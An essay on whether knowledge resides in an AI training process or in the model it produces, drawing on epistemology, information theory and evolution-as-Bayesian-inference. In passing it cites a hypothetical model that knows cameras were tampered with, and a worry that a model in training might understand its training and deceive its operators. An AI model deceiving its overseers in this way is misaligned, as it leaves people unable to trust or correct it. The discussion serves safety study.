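# Whether a training process can know things, or only the model it produces

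## The question, and what could count as the knower

Engineers make most modern AI systems by training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model so that its outputs score better on some measure. The finished model often behaves as if it had information about the world. Some writers say that the model knows things, and others say that the training does, as in "gradient descent knows that this feature matters". These are different claims, and it is not obvious that either is literally true. Philosophers have long argued about what knowing requires, mostly with people in mind. AI safety researchers took up the question because they want to find out what a system knows before anyone relies on it. Natural selection raises the same puzzle, since it also produces organisms suited to their surroundings without anyone instructing it.

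Suppose a company trains a spam filter on its old mail, and the filter works well. An engineer looks inside and finds a large weight on one feature, whether the date line in a message's header is badly formatted. Nobody at the company chose that weight or had ever thought about date lines. The feature is useful because a popular program for sending bulk mail writes the date wrongly, though the engineer may never find this out. The filter contains nothing about bulk-mail programs or why a bad date should matter, yet it blocks the right messages too regularly for luck. Where is the knowledge that badly formatted dates mean spam?

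### How the filter got its number

Strip the filter down to that one feature. Let x be 1 if a message has a bad date and 0 if not. The filter has two adjustable numbers, its parameters: a weight w and a bias b. From these it computes a probability that the message is spam:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(wx + b)}}$$

The data are old messages, each with a label y that a person supplied, 1 for spam and 0 for honest mail. A loss function scores each guess against its label. The usual choice here is −ln p for spam and −ln(1 − p) for honest mail, so a confident wrong answer costs a lot. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and for the weight it works out to (p − y)x. The update rule then moves the weight a little way downhill:

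$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(p - y)\,x$$

Here η is the step size. If both parameters start at zero, p is 0.5. When the filter is then trained on a spam message with a bad date, the gradient is −0.5, and a step size of 0.1 raises the weight to 0.05. An honest message with a bad date would have lowered the weight by the same amount. A message with a good date doesn't change the weight, because x is zero.

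Most practical versions also keep some optimizer state. The most common kind is momentum, where the program stores a running total m of recent gradients. At each step it multiplies m by something like 0.9, adds the new gradient, and moves the weight by −ηm. A gradient from ten steps ago still contributes about a third as much as it did when it was added. Once training ends, the model runs without m.

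Suppose the old mail included 1,000 messages with bad dates, 980 of them spam, and the rest of the mail was half spam and half honest. The bias settles near 0 and the weight near ln(980/20), about 3.9, which gives a bad-date message a 98% chance of being spam. Fifty bad-date messages, 49 of them spam, would have led to the same weight, so the weight preserves the ratio of spam to honest mail but not the number of messages.

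### Three things that might know

The smallest candidate is the optimizer, the bare update rule. It is one line of arithmetic, and engineers use the same line to train chess programs and translation programs. If it contained a fact about date lines, those programs would have started out with that fact too.

The training system is much bigger. It takes in the optimizer together with everything the optimizer uses and stores while running: the labelled mail, the loss function, the momentum total, the step count, any saved copies of the half-trained filter. The training process is this system's activity over time, from the first update to the last. (An activity is an odd sort of thing to credit with knowledge, in the way that it would be odd to say a football match knows the score. When someone says that a process knows, the charitable reading is that the system carrying it out does.)

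The trained model is what remains at the end, the two fixed numbers and the behaviour they give.

When people say "SGD knows", they most likely mean the training system while it runs. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the version of gradient descent that uses one example or a small random batch at each step.) They can hardly mean the update rule, since it sounds silly to say that a formula knows something. Nor do they usually mean the trained model, because the remark tends to come up when someone is explaining why the model came out as it did. Alignment writing also supports this reading. In *Nuances with ascription universality*, a post on a proposed honesty condition for AI systems, Evan Hubinger warns that anyone who looks only at a system's internal cognition will miss much of the optimization behind its output, namely what the training process did. Some speakers surely mean only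 that the gradient contains some information.

Others attribute the knowledge to the model that training produces. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras will show, and a plan that tampers with the cameras so that everything looks fine. They write that in such cases the prediction model "knows" (their quotation marks) facts that the footage does not show.

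### What knowing might take

Philosophers who analyse knowledge usually begin with knowing that something is so. On the traditional account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), a subject S knows a proposition p if and only if p is true, S believes p, and S is justified in believing p. Belief here means outright belief, which is close to being sure, so it would take some argument to show that the filter's 98% counts as belief. The justification condition is meant to rule out lucky guesses. Someone who feels certain for no reason that a coin will land tails doesn't know that it will, even if it does.

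Few epistemologists now think that these conditions are enough. Around 770, the Indian philosopher Dharmottara described a traveller who takes a mirage for water and then finds water under a rock at that spot. The traveller's belief was justified, but it was true only by luck. Most epistemologists still hold that each condition is necessary, so on their view only something that can have beliefs can know anything.

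How the justification condition applies to the spam filter depends on the theory of justification. Internalists hold that justification depends on states inside the subject, such as the evidence it has. The filter's evidence was the old mail, which it no longer has, and a weight of 3.9 could have come from fifty messages or a thousand. So the evidence is in the training system, while the state that most resembles a belief is in the model. Externalists allow factors outside the subject to count. Process reliabilists, for instance, call a belief justified if it came from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. On that view, training matters a great deal as the source of the model's justification, but it can play that role without believing anything. Some people who say that the training process knows may have noticed this role and misdescribed it as knowledge.

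There may also be a weak sense of "know" that requires only true belief. If someone asks how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, the natural answer is the number who say "Vienna", whatever their reasons. Much everyday talk about what chatbots know probably uses this sense. But even this sense requires belief, and Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a machine can represent the world correctly without having any beliefs.

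Their argument depends on what makes a state defective. If you are not the head chef of a French restaurant, it is a mistake to believe that you are, simply because it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining it. Truth is therefore the standard of correctness for belief. They argue that a language model trained only to predict the next word of its training text is not held to this standard. Even if it builds an internal model of the world, the standard set by its training is how well that internal model helps it predict the text, and a false but simpler one that helped more would be better. Falsehood is therefore not a defect in the internal model, so the internal model is not a belief. On their view, further training can change this. When human raters reward truthful answers, truth becomes part of what the internal states are for, and those states can become beliefs.

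If that is right, you cannot tell whether a model believes anything without knowing what its training selected for. This does not make the training system a believer, just as setting the pass mark for an exam does not mean the examiner has taken it. It is also harder than it looks to infer that training with raters selects for truth, because raters reward what seems true to them, which can differ from what is true. The spam filter's labels raise the same problem, since they record what somebody marked as spam.

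Knowing how to do something may be different from knowing facts, though philosophers dispute how the two are related. On the simplest view, knowing how takes the ability to succeed at a task across a fair range of circumstances, whether or not the knower can state anything. The trained filter can sort mail. The training system can make filters, including a new one when spammers change their software, which the fixed filter cannot do. The update rule alone can lower losses of every sort, but only when something else supplies the gradients. A standard loose enough to count this as knowing how would also imply that a screw knows how to fit a threaded hole.

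The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance avoids the question of what is inside a system. To take the stance is to predict something by treating it as a rational agent that acts on its beliefs to get what it desires. Stacy, Gabaldon and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance*, use the idea to design software that works out why people at a petrol station act as they do. They add a caution relevant to trained systems, that an agent may be unaware of the rationale behind its own behaviour, for example when it learned the behaviour instead of planning it. The stance therefore requires only that a knower's behaviour fit this sort of prediction. It is useful when a system's behaviour is too hard to calculate but can still be predicted correctly from beliefs and desires. A filter with two parameters doesn't need it, because anyone can do the sum.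 Deciding how much better than its rivals the prediction must be takes judgement, which later formal versions try to replace with a calculation.

### Why carrying information is too weak

There is a cheaper account on which a thing knows about whatever it carries information about. It needs no subject and no behaviour. Information theory supplies a measure, the mutual information between two things X and Y:

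$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

H is entropy, roughly the number of yes-or-no questions you would need to ask to determine a thing's state. If examining Y saves you ten questions about X, the two share ten bits. The spam filter easily passes this test, but so do too many other things. Tracks in the snow carry information about which animals went by, as Hofweber and colleagues point out, but nobody thinks the snow knows which animals they were.

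Alex Flint (2021), in *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, worked through this difficulty with AI in view. Flint asked what it would mean, at the level of physics, for knowledge to be accumulating in one region of a sealed shipping container that holds animals, plants and computers. The concern was that a robot vacuum might come to understand the people in the home, or that a model in training might come to understand its own training and deceive the people running it. Asking such a system what it knows would be no use, so Flint wanted a definition that someone could apply to its internals.

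Knowledge can't be defined as resemblance, because a map in computer memory looks nothing like the coast it represents. Defining it as mutual information solves that problem but also makes rocks count as knowers. Light from the Earth strikes a rock in orbit and leaves tiny changes on its surface, so the rock acquires an enormous amount of information about human affairs. Similarly, when a computer uses a camera to find an object in a container, the light that reaches the camera also hits the computer's metal case, which then carries information about where the object is.

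One repair is to count only information at a level where the thing operates predictably, such as the ones and zeros in a computer's memory or the letters of DNA. That rules out the rock, but not the data recorder, a machine that stores everything its camera sees and does nothing with it. The recorder carries at least as much information as a machine that condenses the same footage into a usable model of its surroundings, and more than a person who has forgotten the details but understands what happened. Yet Flint would worry far more about a vacuum cleaner with a model of human psychology than about one with a full hard drive.

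A reader called duck_master rejected the counterexamples, telling Flint that mutual information is basically the right definition and that the rock, taken as a quantum object, does know about us. Another reader asked how knowledge could then ever be absent, which seems the stronger point. Flint answered that the interesting property is information in a form ready for action, but conceded that this may stretch the word "knowledge".

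Flint (2021), in *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, tried to turn readiness for action into a test of knowledge. A go-kart with a camera approaches a right-hand bend and begins to plan its turn. If the bend is swapped for a left-hand one at the last moment, the kart does worse than if it had been approaching a left-hand bend all along, because it has partly committed to turning right. A cruder kart that drives straight until it hits a wall does equally well with or without the swap, even if it carries a data recorder. Flint therefore suggests "kidnapping" an agent into many similar environments and measuring how much worse it does than if it had started there. The size of the loss indicates how much the agent had learned about where it was.

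The same test can be applied to the filter's training run as a thought experiment. If we switched halfway through to another company's mail, in which bad dates come mostly from a legitimate old payroll system, the run would have a large positive weight on bad dates where it needs a negative one, and stale momentum as well. For a while it would do worse than a run that started from zero on the new mail. By this test, the run had accumulated something before the switch. None of it was in the update rule, which didn't change, and nearly all of it was in the parameters, that is, in the partly trained model. But this result depends on treating the mail as part of the surroundings, whereas the training system as defined above includes it.

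Flint gave up on this definition too, because of a case in which a ship's crew chart a coastline accurately but the ship sinks before anyone uses the map. No action ever depended on the map, yet it would be strange to say that no knowledge had built up on board. Charlie Steiner suggested in a comment that we call the map knowledge because we expect maps to have readers, and that you would have to model who is around to read it. This seems right about maps, and it means that calling a map knowledge is partly a claim about its expected readers.

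### Datasets and logs

A stored dataset is in the position of the map, or of the go-kart's hard drive. On the information account it would be the best-informed thing in the whole story. Training computes the parameters θ from the data D, and if the rest of the machinery contributes nothing about the world W, a standard theorem of information theory gives:

$$I(W;\theta) \le I(W;D)$$

Training can lose information that its data contains about the world, but it cannot add any. If knowledge were just information, the folder of old mail would therefore always know at least as much about spam as the filter trained on it, even though the folder doesn't block messages. That definition must be wrong, because it implies that learning cannot increase knowledge, and the folder is better described as something to learn from.

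A training log, with its step numbers and losses, is no different while it sits on a disk. But many training systems read their own logs. They stop when the loss on held-back examples begins to rise, or go back to an earlier saved copy after a bad stretch. The log then affects what happens next, as the stored mail does whenever the optimizer draws on it. Neither file knows anything by itself, but the running system that reads them can use the information, which the orbiting rock could not do.

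It is less clear whether that sort of use is enough, and Flint's own judgments support both answers. Flint thinks that natural selection accumulates knowledge, but that a computer finding the square root of two by gradient descent does not, and belongs in the same category as a ball rolling down a hill. The square root is a poor guide to the spam filter, though. Arithmetic alone determines the square root, so there is nothing outside the computer to find out about, whereas the filter's weight came out at 3.9 because of what was in the mail.

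## Natural selection as a process that learns

Others besides Flint credit natural selection with knowledge. The physics paper *What is Life?* (2026) describes evolution as a learning process in which populations acquire information about their surroundings, because the variants that suit those surroundings leave more descendants. This description has a mathematical basis, since under simple conditions the equation for how selection changes a population is the same as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence.

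### One generation of aphids

Aphids clone themselves for much of the year, which keeps the arithmetic easy. Suppose half the aphids on a rose bush are green, 30% are pink and 20% are black. In one generation each green aphid leaves one surviving offspring, each pink one leaves two and each black one leaves four. These numbers are the fitnesses of the three types. The discrete replicator equation gives the make-up of the next generation:

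$$x'_i = \frac{x_i f_i}{\bar f}, \qquad \bar f = \sum_j x_j f_j$$

Here x is a type's share of the population, f is its fitness and f̄ is the mean fitness. The mean is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.9, so the new shares are 0.5/1.9, 0.6/1.9 and 0.8/1.9, or about 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42. The pink aphids' share grows very little because their fitness of 2 is just above the mean.

Now take a doctor who thinks that a patient has one of three diseases, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The patient develops a rash, which the diseases cause in 10%, 20% and 40% of cases. Bayes' rule gives the revised probability of each disease:

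$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}{P(E)}$$

The answers are again 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42.

| Selection | Bayes' rule | Black aphids | Third disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| share before | prior probability | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| fitness | likelihood: how probable the hypothesis makes the evidence | 4 | 0.4 |
| mean fitness | overall probability of the evidence | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| share after | posterior probability | 0.42 | 0.42 |

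Harper (2010), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, set out this correspondence, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, found it independently. A fitness of 4 can't be a probability, so *Redefining Fitness* (Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp, 2025) divides every fitness by a common factor, which then cancels out of the shares. In the example the factor is 10.

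Francis Galton came close to the idea in 1877 with a machine for a lecture on heredity. Beads representing the parents' generation fell past a curved divider that removed some of them, and the rest settled into a new distribution. Statisticians now use the same machine to explain Bayes' theorem, according to Campbell's *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference* (2016).

### Where the posterior would be

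If we take the match between natural selection and Bayesian updating literally, the frequencies of variants in the population are a posterior, and the environment supplies the likelihood. Is that posterior part of the process or its product?

Nothing in any single aphid corresponds to 0.42. In Bayesian terms, a black aphid is more like a copy of one hypothesis. The replicator equation doesn't contain 0.42 either, just as gradient descent doesn't contain facts about date lines. That leaves the population at a given moment. Like the half-trained spam filter, it is both what the process has produced so far and what the process works on next. But engineers eventually stop training a filter and use it. Evolution has no such last step, so the line between process and product is harder to draw.

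An individual organism may still have something like beliefs about its environment. *Thermodynamics + Natural Selection = Bayesian Inference* (Lloyd, 2025) assumes that organisms reproduce in proportion to the useful energy they extract from their surroundings. An organism that behaves as if the states of its surroundings had different probabilities than they do wastes energy, which lowers its growth rate by exactly the penalty that a bad hypothesis receives under Bayes' rule. Lloyd concludes that each organism has an implicit model of its environment, while the population as a whole performs the inference.

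Bettencourt and colleagues have a simple case with two types, which we can picture as annual plants. One doubles in wet years and halves in dry years, and the other does the reverse. Dividing the fitnesses by 2.5 turns them into probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the wet-year plant grows like a forecaster who always gives wet weather an 80% chance. Its long-run growth rate is

$$\bar\gamma = \ln\alpha - H(E) - D(p \,\|\, q)$$

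where α is the scale factor, H(E) is the entropy of the weather and D measures how far the plant's implicit forecast q is from the true frequencies p. If 70% of years are wet, the wet-year plant grows at about 0.28 a year on this logarithmic scale, and the dry-year plant shrinks at the same rate. The wet-year plant takes over. Along the way the population passes through a mix of five wet-year plants to one dry-year plant, whose average forecast is exactly 70%, and it ends up at 80%. Shalizi proved a general version of this for Bayesian updating: under certain conditions, when every hypothesis is wrong, the posterior still concentrates on the ones closest to the truth. In a population, the cost is lost diversity. So if the surviving plants believe anything about the weather, they believe something false.

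The scaling doesn't always work, either. If one type did better than another in every kind of year, its scaled fitnesses would add up to more than the other's, so both sets could sum to one only if you added kinds of year that never happen.

It is also unclear what the population's probabilities measure. The doctor's 0.42 is the chance that the patient has the third disease, but the aphids' 0.42 is, strictly, the chance that an aphid picked at random is black, which is a fact about the aphids and not about the rose bush. It is hard to read 0.42 as the population's confidence that black is the fittest colour, because anyone who counted the offspring in that one generation would already be sure of this.

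### How much the aphids learned

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, avoids talk of belief and measures the information that a population gains:

$$J = \sum_i (x'_i - x_i)\,\log_2\frac{x'_i}{x_i}$$

Frank shows that J equals the amount by which selection raises the average logarithm of fitness. For the aphids, J is about 0.46 bits. If conditions reverse in the next generation, so that green aphids leave four offspring, pink two and black one, the shares return exactly to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. J is again 0.46 bits because, as Frank notes, the measure is the same in both directions. By this measure the population has taken in nearly a bit of information, yet its composition is the same as it was two generations earlier, and it retains no trace of what an observer would have learned, that conditions change.

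John O. Campbell goes further and defines knowledge as 2<sup>−S</sup>, where S is the entropy of the probabilities in a model. By this definition, the aphids' knowledge fell slightly in the first generation, from 0.357 to 0.340, because selection made the mix of colours more even. The score doesn't measure knowledge, because knowledge has to be true and the score depends only on how certain the model is. A bush with nothing but green aphids would get a perfect score of 1 even if green were the worst possible colour.

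### Objections to the match

Shalizi's paper is about when Bayesian updating converges, and it wasn't meant to show that evolution reasons. In an appendix, Shalizi shows that Bayesian updating is "an extra simple case" of the replicator equation. The equation is more general because it allows an organism's fitness to depend on how common its type is. If birds learn to look for whichever aphid is most common, for example, black aphids have an advantage only while they are rare. A likelihood doesn't depend on how probable the hypothesis already seems, so the chance that a disease causes a rash is the same however strongly the doctor suspects the disease. In *Bayes < Darwin-Wallace* (2009), a blog post about the paper, Shalizi calls the parallel a "weird analogy".

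Iacovacci (2026) argues in *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* that although Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation, not everything that follows the equation is doing Bayesian inference. Many things grow in proportion to their size and have shares that sum to one. If a saver has three accounts whose balances grow by factors of 1, 2 and 4, their shares of the total will change just as the aphids' did, but nobody would say that the savings have learned which account pays best.

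The direction of the derivation matters less than Iacovacci suggests, because the two equations are the same whenever fitness doesn't depend on frequency. The bigger problem is that the savings accounts fit the equation perfectly. Frank thinks the analogy does little more than match labels. John O. Campbell replies that a process containing a Bayesian update is Bayesian inference by definition, and that people resist this only out of prejudice in favour of humans. By that definition, the savings accounts are also performing inference. Campbell seems willing to accept such conclusions, and suggests that inference also occurs in quantum physics.

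Mutation causes a different difficulty. With mutation the equation becomes

$$x'_i = \frac{1}{\bar f}\sum_j x_j f_j Q_{ji}$$

where Q<sub>ji</sub> is the fraction of type j's offspring that turn out to be type i. If 1% of each colour's offspring turn out to be each of the other colours, the black aphids reach 0.418 instead of 0.421. The difference is small, but this is no longer Bayes' rule. Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, shows that it matches a method for following something that moves out of sight, such as a ship on a noisy radar. You revise your estimate of the ship's position using the latest signal, then blur the estimate because the ship may have moved. Estimates like this usually forget old signals exponentially fast, so Akyıldız suggests that evolution tracks its environment more than it learns about it.

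Iacovacci's claim that the Bayesian structure collapses once mutation comes in seems too strong, because the selection half of each generation is still a Bayesian update. Forgetting the past also doesn't prevent knowledge of the present. The match with Bayesian updating seems to have a more serious problem, which is that it leaves out the source of new designs. Selection can only change the proportions of types that already exist, so a type with a share of zero stays at zero, just as a hypothesis with a prior of zero can never gain probability. Everything new comes from mutation, which the radar analogy treats only as blur.

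Finite populations are less of a problem. In a real population some types do well or badly by luck, which biologists call drift. Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues (2022), in *Bayes and Darwin*, show that the Wright–Fisher model, a standard model of reproduction in a finite population, is equivalent to a particle filter, a statistical method that approximates a posterior with a limited number of samples. So a finite population can still match Bayesian updating, apart from sampling errors. With ten aphids on the bush, for example, the black ones would disappear by bad luck in about one in 240 generations like the first, even though they are the fittest.

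### Mutation as an experiment

Iacovacci would replace the Bayesian picture with one of causal inference. When an organism that reproduces by cloning has a mutant offspring, the two share almost all their genes and live in the same place. The parent can therefore serve as the control in an experiment and the offspring as the treated patient, and the difference between their fitnesses estimates the effect of the mutation. Because point mutations (changes to single letters of DNA) occur more or less regardless of whether they help, nature has in effect randomised the trial. The change in mean fitness then splits exactly into two parts:

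$$\Delta\bar w = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(w)}{\bar w} + \frac{E[w\,\tau]}{\bar w}$$

Here w is fitness, and τ is the average effect of mutation on a given type's offspring, including those that don't mutate. For the aphids with 1% mutation, selection raises mean fitness by 0.679 and mutation lowers it by 0.007.

Iacovacci's account includes mutation, which the Bayesian match did only awkwardly. But it has narrow conditions of its own, since it deals with clones in a stable environment. The exact split also assumes an infinite population, a limitation that Iacovacci criticizes in the Bayesian view. And even if mutation and selection amount to an experiment, it is hard to see who draws the inference. A biologist who compared enough parents with their mutant offspring could work out what a mutation does, but nobody makes that comparison on the rose bush. Selection depends on how a mutant does against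 the rest of the population, not against its parent in particular.

### How efficiently selection extracts information

Even if selection learns, it might not learn well. *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm* (Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues, 2023) tested this with the Moran process, a simple model of a population of fixed size. At each step one individual reproduces, with fitter individuals more likely to do so, and its offspring replaces another individual at random. The simulated population had 1,000 members of two types, A and B. One type was twice as fit as the other, and the task was to find out which. The researchers treated the fraction of As as the population's confidence that A was fitter.

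They compared this with a Bayesian program that could set up its own experiments. Before each step, the program worked out which mix of As and Bs would make the next birth and death most informative, then ran one step from that mix and revised its probability by Bayes' rule. As its confidence grew, it settled on 734 As in 1,000. Over 12,000 runs with A as the fitter type, the program's confidence levelled off after about 100 steps and the population's after about 10,000, but the population's confidence varied much less from run to run. The researchers conclude that selection is slow but steady, and not an optimal way to extract this kind of information.

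The hundredfold gap probably overstates the difference. The program was given the only two possible situations at the start, including the exact fitness ratios. And the fraction of As can change by only one in a thousand per step, so it couldn't get from half to all in fewer than 500 steps, however good the evidence was. The researchers also used a fairer test, checking at each step whether the more common type was the fitter one. On this test, selection did about as well as a Bayesian observer who watched the population without interfering, and better than a Bayesian program that chose the mix at random. But selection can't choose its experiments. As the fitter type spreads, the population moves away from the most informative mixes, and once only As remain, there is nothing to compare.

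### Knowledge without a knower

Nobody in the rose bush example seems to have the knowledge, but Karl Popper thought that knowledge doesn't need a knower. Irzik (1995) explains the distinction Popper relied on in *Popper's epistemology and world three*. Knowledge in the subjective sense is a state of mind or a disposition to behave in some way. Knowledge in the objective sense consists of problems, theories and arguments in themselves. Popper placed these in a "third world", separate from physical things and mental states, and argued in "Epistemology without a Knowing Subject" that philosophers had paid too much attention to the subjective kind. For example, he thought that a book of logarithms printed by a computer contains knowledge even if nobody ever reads it.

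Popper also held that all new knowledge comes from trial and error, in an amoeba as much as in Einstein. The psychologist Donald Campbell (no connection with John O. Campbell's formula) developed this into a general theory, which he called blind variation and selective retention. The process requires a way to produce variants, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve those that succeed. "Blind" means that the variants arise without foresight of which will work. Campbell thought that natural selection, an animal's trial and error, and scientific research all fit this pattern.

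This is a better argument for evolutionary knowledge than the match with Bayes' rule because it starts from cases that people already agree are knowledge. If a rat comes to know the way through a maze by trying every turn, and a species acquires its camouflage through the same steps, it seems arbitrary to call only the first case knowledge.

Most epistemologists would reply that the rat knows the maze because it ends up with something like a belief about it, or at least an ability it can use, and that trial and error is only how it got there. Since they hold that knowledge requires belief, they would say that the species has adapted without coming to know anything. Popper would reject that requirement, but his objective knowledge consists of things like theories, which can be true or false and which other people can criticise. A 42% share of black aphids doesn't seem to be a theory of this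 kind, since it wouldn't be false even if black turned out to be a bad colour next year.

Even if we accept Popper's view that knowledge can exist without a knower, his argument supports attributing knowledge to the product more than to the process. The logarithms are in the book, even if the computer finished its run long ago. Donald Campbell's theory has a similar result, since selection retains the successful variant. A person who learns by trial and error usually remembers some of the errors too, and can often say what was wrong with them. By contrast, once the green aphids have died out, nothing on the rose bush records that they lived there or what killed them.

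## Reasons for a trait that no organism represents

The green aphids died out for a reason that a biologist could probably find, but nothing on the rose bush records it. The replicator equation doesn't contain the reason either, because it takes each type's fitness as given. People who say that evolution knows something often have a reason like this in mind, especially when the organism seems too simple to represent it.

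The common cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests, and its chick usually hatches a little before the others. National Geographic's *These animal mothers expect other species to raise their young* describes how the chick, its eyes still closed, fumbles around until it bumps into an egg, then works the egg onto its shoulders and heaves it out of the nest. It does the same to any chicks that have already hatched. This gives the cuckoo the host parents' full attention, according to a Bates College page on cowbirds, which also lay in other birds' nests.

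That is a good reason to push out the eggs, but the chick surely doesn't think of it. It can't see what it is pushing, and it knows nothing yet about competing for food. A tendency to shove whatever touches its back would be enough. So the behaviour has a reason that the bird doesn't represent.

### Dennett's reasons without a reasoner

Dennett calls such a reason a free-floating rationale, and *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) describes how we arrive at one. We credit an animal with a clever reason for what it does, then discover that the animal is too simple to have it. If the behaviour is too useful to be a coincidence, we keep the reason and assign it to the evolving lineage instead. The blog post *Nature's Mind* (2005) gives the example of ants that carry dead nestmates away. This keeps the nest clean, but the ants only react to a chemical and have no concept of death or hygiene.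 The post quotes Dennett on who recognised the benefit: "Who else but Mother Nature herself? That is to say: nobody."

Animals can manage very well without understanding what they do. Dennett (1995), in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, imagines a child who studies a weaverbird and then builds an identical nest, following the same steps in the same order. The two would look the same on film, but the child has thoughts about the nest, while the bird apparently runs a set of small special-purpose routines. Dennett compares this to the need-to-know rule in espionage, under which agents get only the information their part of the mission requires. The comparison is slightly misleading, because a spy's superiors know the whole plan, while nobody knows the whole plan behind a bird's behavior.

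Dennett is willing to attribute such reasons to natural selection, at least as a way of talking. He thinks we can take the intentional stance towards it and treat it as a designer with aims. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, argues that explaining an adaptation and explaining a person's action are the same kind of explanation, applied on very different time scales. He accepts that selection has no foresight and can only filter the variants that turn up. But he says some engineers are dull too and adopt a good design only if it happens to occur to them, so he sees only a difference of degree between selection and human designers.

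Against this, von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, objects that Mother Nature's "beliefs" add nothing to these explanations, since she simply does what she "desires". Beliefs affect what people do, so someone who wants a drink but wrongly thinks the tap is broken will stay thirsty. Selection has no obvious counterpart, because if the chicks that push leave more descendants, pushing spreads. Dennett could answer that organisms often suit conditions that no longer hold, which looks rather like acting on an outdated belief. But the outdated assumption is then in the organisms, which are the product of selection. If von Bülow is right, the stance attributes aims but not beliefs to selection, which on the usual view of knowledge isn't enough for selection to know anything.

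Another critic, in the blog post *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales* (2015), calls the notion an unhelpful reification, meaning that it turns a way of talking into a thing. On a more modest reading, pushing spread because the chicks that pushed got more food. This is an ordinary causal claim that doesn't need Mother Nature. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that the theory of natural selection can't justify even claims like this.

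### Fodor's frog

A frog snaps at small dark things that move. In its pond nearly all of these are flies, so a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at small dark things will eat the same meals and leave the same number of tadpoles. Fodor, in *Against Darwinism* (2008), asks which of the two selection favoured. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. If two traits always occur together, any process that selects organisms with one also selects organisms with the other.
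2. Selecting *for* a trait is different. Suppose Granny breeds zinnias to sell, and the ones that sell best happen to have big roots. She is selecting for price and not for roots, which she may never have thought about.
3. The difference lies in what would happen if the two traits came apart. If buyers began to prefer zinnias with short roots, Granny would breed those.
4. Only two things could settle what would happen: the aims of a mind that does the selecting, or general laws about which traits beat which.
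5. Natural selection has no mind.
6. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends on everything else. Being green is good camouflage only against something green, and even then it may stop a mate from finding you.
7. So selection can't be for one of the two traits and not for the other.

*What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), which Fodor wrote with the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, applies the same reasoning to hearts, which pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Biologists say that there was selection for pumping and that the noise was a by-product, but every animal with one trait has the other. On this reasoning, we also couldn't use the theory to show that selection in the cuckoo was for the food, because emptying the nest always brings both more food and more room.

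Fodor argues that no amount of evidence would show which trait was selected for, because natural selection itself doesn't distinguish the traits. The same reasoning threatens a popular theory of what thoughts are about, which says that a frog's brain state is about flies because there was selection for detecting flies. Fodor thinks this is circular. "Selection for" depends on how we describe the target, just as "thinks about" does, so in his view the theory relies on the very feature of thought it is meant to explain.

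### Which steps Sober and Dennett reject

The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober agrees that natural selection has no mind, and that selection for one of two traits that occur together has implications for what would happen if the two were separated. But Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, points out that "selection for" is a causal notion. There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. A heart's pumping blood does this, but its thumping doesn't. So Sober rejects the claim that the aims of a mind and laws of selection are the only two options, at least if "law" means something that experience has to confirm.

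Sober describes a toy that holds large red balls, medium yellow ones and small green ones. It also contains discs, with smaller holes in the lower ones. When someone shakes the toy, the red balls stay at the top and the green ones reach the bottom. The toy sorts for size and not for colour, even though the two always go together and the toy has no mind. Fodor concedes in a footnote that the structure of such a device determines what it sorts for. Sober reasonably asks why structures in nature couldn't do the same.

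Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini later replied that what a sieve sorts for depends on its user, since a cook sifting flour wants the small particles and a prospector wants the large ones. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, grants this but notes that both users are sorting by size, not colour.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also accept that experiments can separate causes in other cases. If you wonder whether the whisky or the ice in your drink made you tipsy, you can try each without the other. Sober would do the same with hearts: muffle the thumping in some animals, stop the pumping in others, and see which ones suffer. Geneticists similarly disable one of two genes that normally occur together. The experimenters have minds, but the causal difference they discover was there already. This seems to me the decisive reply, because Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini admit that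 there is a fact about which trait helps, and that leaves nothing further for selection to "distinguish".

Sober also thinks there are laws of selection, once we specify the circumstances. His example is R. A. Fisher's theory of sex ratios. Suppose 80 males and 20 females mate at random and have 160 young between them. Every young animal has one father and one mother, so the average male has two offspring and the average female has eight. If sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, a parent with only daughters can expect four times as many grandchildren as one with the same number of sons. So whenever males are in the majority, there is selection for producing daughters. This principle is general and implies what would happen in populations that never existed, which is all that Fodor's argument requires of a law. Sober regards it as a mathematical truth, and doesn't much mind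 whether anyone calls it a law.

Dennett agrees with Fodor that natural selection has no literal mind, but he rejects the assumption that a literal mind would settle facts about aims more precisely than interpretation can. He had explained why in 1988 with the example of a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. The machine also accepts the Panamanian quarter-balboa, a coin of the same size and weight. Accepting a balboa is an error in New York, but it is correct if someone buys the machine for use in Panama because it takes balboas, even though nothing inside the machine has changed. Dennett thinks the same applies to frogs and people, so if two interpretations fit an organism and its history equally well, there is no deeper fact about which is right.

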